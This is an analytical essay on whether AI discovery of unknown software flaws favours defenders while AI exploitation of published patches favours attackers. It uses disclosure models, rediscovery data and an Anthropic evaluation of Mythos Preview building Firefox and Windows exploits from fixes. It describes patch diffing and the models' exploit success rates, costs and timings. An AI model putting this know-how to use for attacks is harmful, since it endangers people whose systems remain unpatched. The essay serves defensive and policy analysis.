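# AI Exploitation of Known Software Flaws and AI Discovery of Unknown Ones: Which Side Gains?

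## What are zero-days and n-days, and what is the dispute?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a program that an attacker could use to break its security. A zero-day is a flaw the software's developer does not know about, so defenders have had zero days to respond. An n-day is a flaw that has become public, normally along with a fix, and remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

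Zero-days and n-days both do harm. In 2025 an extortion group exploited a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package for running a firm's finances and operations. The group was breaking into companies by August, weeks before Oracle had a patch, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of a year of zero-day attacks (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 exploited an n-day. It struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), and spread through machines that still lacked it.

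AI models can now do the work behind both kinds of attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds previously unreported flaws and turns published fixes into working attacks. Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The dispute is about whether these two abilities help the same side. One argument is that finding unknown flaws mainly helps defenders, while exploiting known ones mainly helps attackers. Whether this is right depends on what happens to a flaw between the original mistake and the last installed fix.

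### One invented flaw

Suppose thousands of programs use an open-source library that reads image files. In 2014 a programmer adds support for captions stored inside photographs and forgets to check that a caption fits into the memory set aside for it. Nobody notices, so the library now contains a zero-day, which may stay there for a long time. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues report had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, though that operating system is known for its security.

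In January 2026 a researcher finds the missing check and reports it privately to the library's maintainer, the person responsible for checking reports and accepting fixes. This is day 0. Private reporting with later publication is called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated disclosures since 1988 according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, describes how the process should work in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The maintainer confirms the report and gives the researcher a date for the patch, which the researcher may test. The flaw is under embargo until the agreed day, though the maintainer may share the patch privately with firms that build the library into their own products. The maintainer and researcher then both publish advisories, and a record with a CVE identifier, the public label for a disclosed flaw, follows soon after.

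On day 30, the maintainer of the image library adds the fix to its public source code with a dull description and no announcement. On day 50, she releases a new version and publishes the advisory. A photographer's laptop updates itself on day 51. A hospital uses the library in an imaging server that it updates only during scheduled maintenance, so it installs the new version on day 140. A cheap network camera contains an old copy that its manufacturer never updates.

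Up to day 0, the image flaw is a zero-day on almost any definition. Definitions differ for the period between day 0 and day 30, when the maintainer knows about the flaw but users have no protection. Xiao and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, so by their definition it is no longer one. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw as a zero-day only if someone used it in an attack before a patch was public, so by their definition the image flaw might never be one.

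The patch gap opens on day 30. Google's *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, written for people who work on Chrome, defines the gap as the time between putting a fix into the public source code and shipping it to users. It calls an attack in that period n-day exploitation, because anyone watching the source can see the fix. By that definition the image library's gap is 20 days, which is realistic, since the median wait for a release was 19 days for the recent Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues examined. But users remain exposed until they install the release, so the relevant gap here runs from when the fix becomes visible to when it is installed on a particular machine. Measured that way, the gap is 21 days for the laptop and 110 for the hospital server, and it never closes for the camera.

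Counts of zero-days depend on the definition. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 in 2025, counting flaws that attackers used. Anthropic speaks of thousands that Mythos Preview found in a few weeks, counting flaws that nobody had known about, whether or not anyone would ever have used them. The larger figure therefore does not mean that the supply of attacks has multiplied. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) found that the meaning shifts again in research on intrusion detection, where many systems that claim to catch zero-days really look for unusual behaviour on a network. In two decades of documented incidents, the flaw was new but the attackers' behaviour was often ordinary. CERT/CC deliberately avoids the term "zero-day vulnerability" in its guidance.

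CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* replaces the two labels with six yes-or-no facts: the vendor knows of the flaw, a fix is ready, a given user has installed it, the public knows of the flaw, an exploit is public, and someone has observed attacks. The first three can only happen in order, because nobody can install a fix that does not exist or write one for a flaw they have not heard of. That leaves four possible combinations. The other three can each be true or false at any stage, which gives eight combinations, so the model has 32 states. Progress towards a fix and the spread of knowledge about the flaw happen in parallel, and either can get ahead of the other. In the Oracle case, for example, attacks came before a fix was available, while in a "silent fix" users receive the repair and the public never learns why.

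The same model also implies that the dispute barely applies to a web service run by the company that owns it. The company can install a fix everywhere at once, before saying anything in public, so the flaw need never become an n-day. The dispute is mainly about software that other people have to install.

### Why a fix points to the flaw

The repair to the image library might be a few added lines that reject any photograph whose caption is too long. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one, a technique called patch diffing, can see which lines changed and infer what the old code failed to check. An attacker who does this knows where to look for the flaw and doesn't have to search the whole library. Xiao and colleagues call the patch a "roadmap" to the bug and say that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

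With closed-source products such as Windows, the attacker has only the compiled programs to compare, and these lack the names and structure that make source code readable. This slows the work, and the delay used to give defenders time to roll out updates. A developer can leave out the explanation of a change, as in the invented case, but can do little to hide the change itself from anyone who compares the two versions. Leaving out the explanation also gives users less reason to hurry, because they may not know that the update matters.

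People tried to automate patch diffing long before language models existed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues formally defined the problem as automatically generating an exploit, given a program P and its patched version P′, for the flaw that the patch fixes. They reported exploits for five Microsoft programs, generated from patches distributed through Windows Update. The security firm Errata Security replied in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that the paper was overstated, because its "exploits" were not working exploits and it automated only one of the many steps towards one, in certain cases.

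### Proof of concept, working exploit, attack

Errata Security's complaint applies just as well to claims about AI, so the steps need separate names.

A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw. For the image library it would be a photograph that crashes the program. Xiao and colleagues, whose n-day tests of Anthropic's models score this step separately, treat it as one of the hardest, since it shows that the attacker has located the flaw and can trigger it on demand. It may also be where things end. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes where none should go, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a functioning exploit on it. (For some flaws a crash is damage enough. The old OpenBSD flaw would let an outsider knock machines offline again and again.)

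A working exploit uses the flaw to gain a real capability, such as running the attacker's own code. Prices reflect the difference between such an exploit and a mere defect. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) cite a broker reported in 2024 to be offering $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, and stress that such sums buy exclusive, working access rather than knowledge of a bug alone.

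To attack a real target, the attacker also has to find machines that have the flaw, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment, counts these extra steps in the defenders' favour, since each one is another chance to catch the intruder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, notes that an attacker has to both find a weakness and exploit it. For an n-day, the published fix removes most of the work of finding it.

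### The argument, premise by premise

Security writers borrow the phrase "offence-defence balance" from military strategy, where it compares what each side must invest to win (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). The traditional worry in computing is that the balance favours offence, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Official assessments of AI's effect on the balance tend to be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that discovering flaws rapidly helps attackers but also helps defenders who find and patch them first, and it leaves the balance open. The asymmetry argument is an attempt to reach a more definite answer by considering discovery and n-day exploitation separately.

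1. A developer who finds a flaw can remove it for everyone.

One fix works for every copy of the program, and the people who install it need not know the flaw existed. An attacker who finds the same flaw has to break into each victim's system separately, and loses the advantage as victims install the fix.

But finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and fixes may lag behind reports. Somebody has to confirm each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and release it. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI makes unconfirmed reports easy to produce, so the limiting step becomes review by maintainers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, in part because Anthropic had human experts check the most serious reports before sending them on.

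2. Attackers can use a disclosed flaw only where the fix is missing.

This is close to true by definition. It implies that an n-day loses value as users update, which is why Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* urges organisations to install every security fix. The same page warns that n-day attacks become easier and cheaper once a fix is out, so an n-day's value may rise before it falls.

When users install patches late, known flaws stay exploitable in many places for a long time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a survey of 150 respondents in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment applied patches monthly or more often, and nearly half named fear of downtime as a main obstacle. Even a browser that downloads its own updates stays exposed until someone restarts it.

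3. AI speeds up both finding and exploiting.

The First Key Update reports that in 2025 one system in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 77% of the flaws planted across 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to exploit flaws. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching.

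This premise applies to attackers too, since they also search for unknown flaws. Charrier and colleagues expect them to use AI for it during 2026. They also describe a campaign, which they attribute to spies linked to China, that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code that the thieves could search for new flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw first has a zero-day, and premise 2 doesn't help defenders against it because no fix exists. The outcome then depends on who is faster, and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes this dependence in a formal model of attack, discovery and patching.

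4. So discovery favours defenders, and n-day exploitation favours attackers.

Under this argument, a developer or a government could treat the two abilities differently, encouraging the first and restricting the second. Anthropic's researchers instead distinguish the short term from the long term. They think attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, but that defenders will gain in the long run, as they did with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program random inputs until it fails. People also feared that fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it is now a standard part of securing open-source software.

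The objection is that the two halves of the conclusion are connected, because every flaw that a defender finds and fixes becomes a new n-day on machines that have not yet installed the fix. The invented caption flaw went unnoticed for more than eleven years, until the researcher's report led to a fix that anyone could study by comparing two versions of a file. The number of fixes is already large. Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs in two recent versions, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to Android Enterprise, and Microsoft fixed a record of more than 600 flaws in July 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Carlini and colleagues themselves expect more disclosures to bring more attacks in the period before users patch. Discovery still benefits defenders overall if attackers would soon have found the same flaws on their own, or if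 the fixes reach most machines before the exploits do. If neither holds, finding and fixing a flaw may temporarily leave some users worse off than if nobody had looked.

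## When does finding and fixing a flaw make users safer?

Most people would rather an honest researcher found a flaw than a criminal did. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla pointed out that if the researcher hadn't found it, perhaps nobody would have. In that case, the patch and the advisory teach attackers about a flaw that would otherwise have hurt no one.

Rescorla treated this as a choice facing a researcher who has just found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If she reports it, attackers learn of it when the fix comes out, and attacks go on until enough people have patched or the attackers lose interest. Rescorla calls the cost of these attacks Cpub. If she keeps quiet and an attacker later finds the same flaw, there is also a period of secret attacks, costing Cpriv, before somebody notices and the public phase begins anyway. If she keeps quiet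 and no attacker finds it, nobody pays anything. So reporting lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

r × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

where r is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If r is 50%, the secret attacks have to cost more than the public ones. If r is 10%, they have to cost more than nine times as much.

Rescorla doubted that secret attacks did so much harm. Few attackers know of a flaw before it is published, and one who uses it widely will eventually hit a machine whose operator notices. He cites an estimate that such secrets leak after about a month. After publication, anyone can attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. That fits Rescorla's argument, but it doesn't settle which phase does more harm, since the number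 of attacks before disclosure may be tiny and, as Rescorla accepts, secret attackers probably pick more valuable victims.

Rescorla thought the vendor of a closed-source product might avoid the problem by fixing flaws quietly, though he mentioned persistent rumours that attackers were already reverse-engineering patches.

### Do flaws run out?

Rescorla estimated r from how fast a program runs out of flaws. If people find flaws in no particular order, two searchers will often find the same one in a program that has only a few, and each fix will noticeably reduce the number left. In a program with a vast number of flaws, two searchers will almost never find the same one, and fixing some will make little difference. A falling rate of new reports is therefore evidence that the program has few flaws and that rediscovery is likely.

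He looked for such a fall in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, using ICAT, a US government database of known flaws, and found no clear one. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, and found a significant decline for only one of the four years he tested, 1999. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, he estimated that half of a program's flaws would be found in about 2.5 years.

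He argued that even this did not justify disclosure, because harm later is better than harm now. If society discounts future harm at 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if the attacks that follow an attacker's discovery do about 12% more damage than those that follow a researcher's report. At a discount rate of 12%, they have to do about 52% more. This argument weakens if AI speeds up rediscovery, because keeping a flaw secret then delays the harm by less. If flaws are rediscovered ten times as fast, his formula gives about 1% instead of 12%, and about 5% instead of 52%.

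Rescorla claimed that the benefits of looking for flaws should have been visible in the data but weren't, and he called for better data. He did not claim to have shown that looking for flaws was harmful.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined whether flaws were running out in OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long put security first, so if its flaws were not running out, those in less careful projects presumably weren't either. The ICAT vulnerability database often listed only the versions someone had tested, which could make a flaw look much younger than it was, so they traced each flaw through seven and a half years of OpenBSD's own version history.

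Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 had been in the code from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the expected rate fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. The model also implied that people had found about two-thirds of all the old flaws. But progress was slow, and the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years before anyone reported it.

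How far this generalises is unclear. OpenBSD was a favourable case, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the fall could reflect less searching. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Some old flaws still survive. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was also in OpenBSD, so it must date from about the start of Ozment and Schechter's study period.

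### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla inferred how often flaws are rediscovered from how fast the supply of flaws runs out. This only works if people find flaws in random order, which he knew was not quite true, since some flaws are obvious enough that several people find them. Ozment argued in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) that such cases were too common to ignore, and counted them directly. He used Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several reporters for one flaw, and asked the reporters or read their published accounts to check that they had worked independently.

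Two later studies used much larger collections. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for flaws that two different parties had reported. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, was based on rare access to the private stock of a group of exploit developers. Both studies addressed whether governments should keep zero-days for their own use or report them. The answer depends on the same probability that someone else will find the flaw, because keeping it puts the public at less risk if nobody else is likely to find it.

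| Study | Flaws examined | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to outside reporters, 2002–2004 | Another independent report while Microsoft prepared the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 reported flaws in four products | A report of the same flaw by a different party | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% (Chrome) to 21.9% (Android) |
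| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 privately held exploits, 2002–2016 | Someone else found and published the flaw | 5.7% after a year |

The chance that somebody else will publish a flaw depends heavily on how much time passes. In RAND's collection of flaws, it was under 1% in the first ninety days and 5.7% in the first year, and 40% of the flaws became public over the whole life of the collection, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. (The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it holds.) Ablon made the same point at the Black Hat security conference in 2017. Ordinary reported bugs are rediscovered much sooner. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report.

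The kinds of flaw also differ. RAND's data covered flaws that skilled people had turned into working exploits, which stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. Bug reports include plenty of flaws that many people could find. Duplicates are also hard to count. Herr and colleagues had to lower their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three points, partly because Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates and others were repeat reports by one person.

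More importantly, none of these studies measures the chance that an attacker finds a flaw that a defender has found, which Rescorla's formula requires. Ozment counts only people who reported the flaws they found, as do Herr and colleagues. RAND's count leaves out anybody who found the same flaw and kept it secret, as an attacker would. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence about attackers, which is that others had already found and exploited one of five serious flaws in a leaked collection from the US National Security Agency. They warn against treating this 20% as a general rate.

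AI could raise or lower the true figure. One reason people find the same flaws, according to Ozment, is that they use similar tools. If attackers and defenders run similar models over the same code, they may well find the same flaws, and fixing what the defenders find would then remove flaws that attackers were about to use. If only defenders have the strongest model, it will find some flaws that attackers would not have found for years.

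### An illustrative race

A small model makes the debate easier to follow. Its numbers are round figures chosen to show how the parts interact, not estimates.

Suppose defenders find a flaw in a program at a constant rate d and attackers find it at a constant rate a. The probability that defenders find it first is then d/(a + d). A rate of 0.1 a year means a roughly 10% chance of discovery each year. RAND's figures suggest that 0.1 is a reasonable starting point for discovery before AI, since a 5.7% chance of discovery in a year corresponds to a rate of about 0.06, and an average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.14.

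| Defenders' rate (d) | Attackers' rate (a) | Defenders first | Average wait until someone finds it | Average time attackers alone know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% | 11 months | 1 month |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 11 months | 9 years |

The last column is an average over all flaws, counting zero for those that defenders find first. It assumes that defenders learn of a flaw only by searching. If attacks reveal the flaw after about a month, as in the estimate Rescorla cites, the true times are much shorter.

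If only defenders become ten times faster, they find a flaw first 91% of the time. If attackers speed up equally, the odds return to 50%, but both sides find the flaw ten times sooner, so the period in which only attackers know about it is also ten times shorter. An equal speed-up therefore still helps defenders with old flaws, if they can fix what they find. The worst case is when attackers adopt the tools and the software's developer doesn't.

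### Exposure after the fix

Fixing a flaw starts a different race, between attackers writing exploits and users installing the fix. Suppose a share e^(−t/T) of machines still lack the fix t days after it becomes visible, where T is the average time to install. If a working exploit appears on day t, the average machine is exposed for T·e^(−t/T) days.

If users take an average of 30 days to install a fix (T = 30) and an exploit appears on day 30, average exposure is 11 days. An exploit on day 30 is roughly the pace of skilled people before AI, since RAND's group took a median of 22 days to build an exploit for a flaw it had found. If the exploit appears on day 1 instead, average exposure rises to 29 days. If users also cut their average installation time to 7 days, exposure falls to 6 days, which is less than the original 11.

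Exposure can never exceed T, however quickly the exploit arrives. Once attackers need only a day to build an exploit, cutting that to an hour adds less than one day to the 29 days of exposure. Nearly all further change has to come from how fast people install fixes. Rescorla expected something like this, writing that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive and that attackers' ability to build malware quickly from patches would make it less attractive.

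The formula makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that users can install the fix as soon as attackers can see it. In the invented image library example, the fix was visible on day 30 but not released until day 50. An exploit on day 31 would have left the photographer's laptop exposed for 20 days and the hospital server for 109. An exploit on day 60 would not have affected the laptop but would have left the hospital server exposed for 80 days. The second assumption is that every device is eventually patched, but the network camera never is.

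### When disclosure breaks even

Both races feed into one condition. Disclosing and fixing a flaw reduces expected losses if

p × L0 > q × L1

Here p is the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw anyway, and L0 is the loss if they had. q is the chance that they attack because of the disclosure, and L1 is the loss if they do. Rescorla's condition is the special case in which public attacks are certain to follow disclosure. Mosk likewise argues that a flaw is worth finding only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it.

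If L0 = L1 and p = 2%, attackers would use 20 of 1,000 flaws without disclosure. With disclosure, they would use 10 if q is 1%, which leaves users better off, but 40 if AI raises q to 4%, which leaves users worse off. In this example, disclosure makes users safer only when q is below 2%.

But AI would probably raise p as well as q. Suppose p is 2% because the software stays in use for five years, attackers find each flaw at a rate of 0.1 a year (a 39% chance over the five years), and they have a 5% chance of using a flaw they find. If attackers find flaws ten times as fast, they find nearly all of them in five years and p rises to 5%, so disclosure helps again even with q at 4%. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studies Chromium and Firefox, notes that attackers may take so long to find a flaw that the component is obsolete first, in which case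 fixing it achieved little.

L1 changes too, if losses grow in proportion to exposure. Adding the exposure figures one at a time, with L0 fixed at 1:

| What has changed | p | q | L1 | Loss avoided (p × L0) | Loss caused (q × L1) | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 1% | 1 | 2% | 1% | Helps |
| Attackers use more n-days | 2% | 4% | 1 | 2% | 4% | Harms |
| They also find flaws ten times faster | 5% | 4% | 1 | 5% | 4% | Helps |
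| Exploits also arrive on day 1, not day 30 | 5% | 4% | 2.6 | 5% | 10.5% | Harms |
| Users also install in 7 days, not 30 | 5% | 4% | 0.55 | 5% | 2.2% | Helps |

The last two rows overstate the swings a little, because a zero-day also goes through a public phase once somebody discovers the attacks, so L0 would rise and fall with L1. It is unclear whether L0 is normally larger than L1. Users have no fix to install during a zero-day attack, which raises L0, but a few careful spies with a zero-day may do less total damage than a worm that spreads through unpatched machines, as WannaCry did.

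The table's starting values are made up, so it cannot show whether disclosure helps today. It does show that no single AI capability determines whether disclosure helps, and that someone who believes faster n-day exploits have made it harmful must also believe that attackers' own discovery of new flaws has not kept up, or that patching will stay slow.

### Can the balance change direction?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Murphy and Stone, gives their two reasons. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and when both sides search only a little, the defender has probably missed the flaw the attacker found. But a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find them all.

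The race model can produce the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument implies, in which AI could make year-old software less safe for a while and then much safer. Multiplying a and d by ten leaves each side's odds of finding a flaw first at 50%, but it changes how many flaws attackers know and defenders don't in software of a given age. Take a program with 100 flaws, one year after release. If both sides search at a rate of 0.1, there are about 9 such flaws. At a rate of 1 there are about 23, because attackers have found most of the flaws and defenders have still missed more than a third. At a rate of 10 there are practically none. The number rises at first even though each increase in the search rate shortens the time that attackers know about a flaw before defenders find it.

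This argument assumes that no new flaws are added. Murphy and Stone note that real systems keep changing, and that new features, vendors' updates and even security fixes can introduce flaws. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a year. If both sides have a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, attackers alone know about 100 flaws on average in the long run. If both rates rise to 1, that number falls to 10. But if AI-assisted programming also produced new flaws ten times as fast, it would return to 100. Faster discovery on both sides lowers the number only if discovery speeds up by a larger factor than the introduction of new flaws.

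The argument also holds only if defenders invest. Murphy and Stone think that most organisations invest too little or nothing, and that analysts who reason from the offence-defence balance tend to assume they invest enough. When a developer does not search its software for flaws, the last row of the race table applies, and defenders find the flaw first only 9% of the time.

### Do attackers learn faster?

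*The Collapse*, Zero Day Clock's campaigning history of computer insecurity, summarises an argument by Sergej Epp, of the security firm Sysdig, for expecting AI to help attackers more than defenders. AI improves fastest at tasks where success is easy to check. An attacker learns at once whether an exploit works, but a defender who wants to know whether an alert is real or a system is secure has to rely on evidence that is ambiguous and takes time and effort to gather.

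This argument is persuasive for building exploits from published fixes. In the model it would mean a higher q and a smaller t, the changes that make disclosure harmful. It is much weaker for discovery, because a developer can run an attack against her own program as easily as a criminal can. Mosk describes Mythos Preview returning a working exploit with its report. So easy verification should raise d as well as a.

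It is easy to test whether a repair stops the old exploit but hard to make sure that it breaks nothing else for thousands of users. Installation depends little on learning, because the hospital is waiting for scheduled maintenance, which feedback won't speed up. Checking isn't always easy for the attacker either. He can test an exploit endlessly on his own copy of a program, but he rarely has a copy of the victim's network, and a failed attempt on the real one may alert someone. If Epp is right about exploits, his point supports the asymmetry argument's claim about n-days, but he gives no reason to think that defenders lose the race for unknown flaws.

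### Attackers choose their targets

So far the model has treated attackers' decisions about each flaw as independent. Some attacks, such as Stuxnet, need several flaws, so fixing one can stop the whole attack. More often, attackers have more flaws than they can use. Murphy and Stone argue that before AI, attacks were limited by the number of skilled people available to carry them out, because there were always more vulnerable companies than anyone could get to. A gang that can manage 50 attacks a month will carry out 50 whether it has 100 known flaws to choose from or 1,000. In that case q falls as the number of disclosures grows, and the break-even condition overstates the harm from each one.

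If AI does the labour, this limit loosens. Murphy and Stone expect attacks to spread to firms that were previously not worth the trouble, many of which run old software and are slow to patch. A single average for T does not show these firms. Suppose nine machines in ten install fixes in 7 days on average and the tenth takes 200 days. If an exploit appears on day 1, average exposure is about 25 days, and the slow tenth accounts for almost four-fifths of it. If attackers pick out those machines, faster patching on the other nine-tenths would do little to reduce their opportunities.

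## How quickly can AI turn a published fix into an attack?

In the exposure example, moving the first working exploit from day 30, roughly the human pace, to day 1 more than doubled average exposure. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. The best evidence on whether AI can realistically produce an exploit by day 1 is the study by Xiao and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2026, along with several benchmarks that partly test its findings.

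### Eighteen fixes to Firefox

Xiao and colleagues started with Firefox because it is close to a best case for defenders. The browser downloads its own updates, and its developer, Mozilla, now releases small ones about once a week. If an attacker can build an exploit before Firefox users get the fix, users of most other software are probably worse off. The team used 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript in web pages. JavaScript engines are the most common way into a browser in real attacks. Mozilla shipped the fixes in February and March 2026, and all had been public for at least 90 days, so the test recreated the patch gap retrospectively.

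The model had a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the changed source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of the engine, from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the advisory, the original reporter's triggering input and Mozilla's private bug ticket. They also removed the maintainer's test for the fix, since such tests can show how to trigger the flaw.

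A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old build but not the new one, which confirmed that the model had hit the right flaw. Six of Anthropic's models tried each flaw three times, with a budget of three million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) per attempt. Opus 4.5 produced proofs of concept for 2 of the 18 flaws, the later Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview's first took about 12 minutes, 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes, and the last took about three hours.

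The researchers then gave the three best models 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. An attacker with an inconsistent model can still succeed by paying for more attempts, so inconsistency mainly adds cost and time.

The second stage tested for a working exploit. Each model started from its own fastest proof of concept and had three more attempts. A valid exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code is not allowed to access, and had to fail on the fixed build. Mythos Preview wrote its first in just under an hour and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none. Opus 4.8 therefore came close to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. If someone had run Mythos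 Preview on the day the fix appeared in Mozilla's public source code, the first exploit would have been ready about 18 days before the fix shipped in Firefox 148.

### Twenty-one fixes to Windows

The same team then tested the models on Windows, where attackers have no source code to compare. They chose 21 flaws from January and February 2026, after the training data of every model they tested ends. All were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and could let a user with a limited account take full control of the machine. The team picked this type because a script can check whether the takeover worked.

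This time the model did get the advisory, a short public notice of the flaw's type and severity. It also got the old and new compiled files, the function names that Microsoft publishes, an automatic reconstruction of the old code and a list of the changed functions. An attacker could have assembled all this on the day of the patch. The model tested its work on a live copy of Windows Server 2025.

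Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. Preparing the reconstructed code beforehand took about two hours of computing. Opus 4.8 crashed the system through 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 through 13 each. Only Mythos Preview took full control of the system, using eight flaws at a cost of about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close several times but could not combine the steps into a working attack.

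Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14. These only cause a crash, which falls short of the exploitation that the ratings concern, but the model also took full control through one flaw in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft has calibrated its ratings to human researchers and may have to revise them. Any organisation that uses the ratings to decide which patches can wait may have to revise those decisions too.

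### From a test exploit to an attack

None of these exploits would get an outsider into a computer on its own. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone. In the full browser, an attacker who takes over the engine is normally still inside a sandbox, which keeps web content away from the user's files and other programs. The attacker needs another flaw to get out. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers do combine flaws of both kinds, but the study did not test whether a model could.

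The timings also favour the model, because the study reports the fastest of three attempts for each flaw. An attacker who ran the model once would often wait longer or get nothing. The number of exploits, 8 out of 18, may be too low, since someone willing to pay for thirty attempts per flaw might get more.

Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that one person with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 21 Windows flaws, at a cost of $15,700, and the eighth Firefox exploit took about 12 hours. Anthropic's specialists had set up the test machines and the scripts that ran and checked the model's code, and an amateur would have to reproduce that setup. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations. The models that anyone could buy produced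 at most two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones, even with their safeguards switched off.

Anthropic tested its own models, and a company that sells AI can benefit from a reputation for powerful systems. The grading left fairly little room for judgement because an exploit either reads the secret file or doesn't, though a language model did screen the Windows results for cheating. The choice of software and flaws is harder for outsiders to assess, and with only 39 flaws, a different selection could have given quite different rates.

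The study also leaves out the other steps of a real attack, such as finding targets and avoiding detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that writing the exploit was the step with the greatest shortage of skilled people. If so, the other steps will now limit attackers more, and measuring how much will require records of real attacks.

Once an exploit takes less than a day to build, building it faster barely changes exposure. It matters more how many fixes yield an exploit at all, how much each exploit costs and how many people have a model that is good enough to build one. Other researchers' tests are useful mainly as evidence on these three factors.

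### What other tests found

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The test is only partly independent. University researchers designed it, but some co-authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic collaborated on the Mythos Preview runs.

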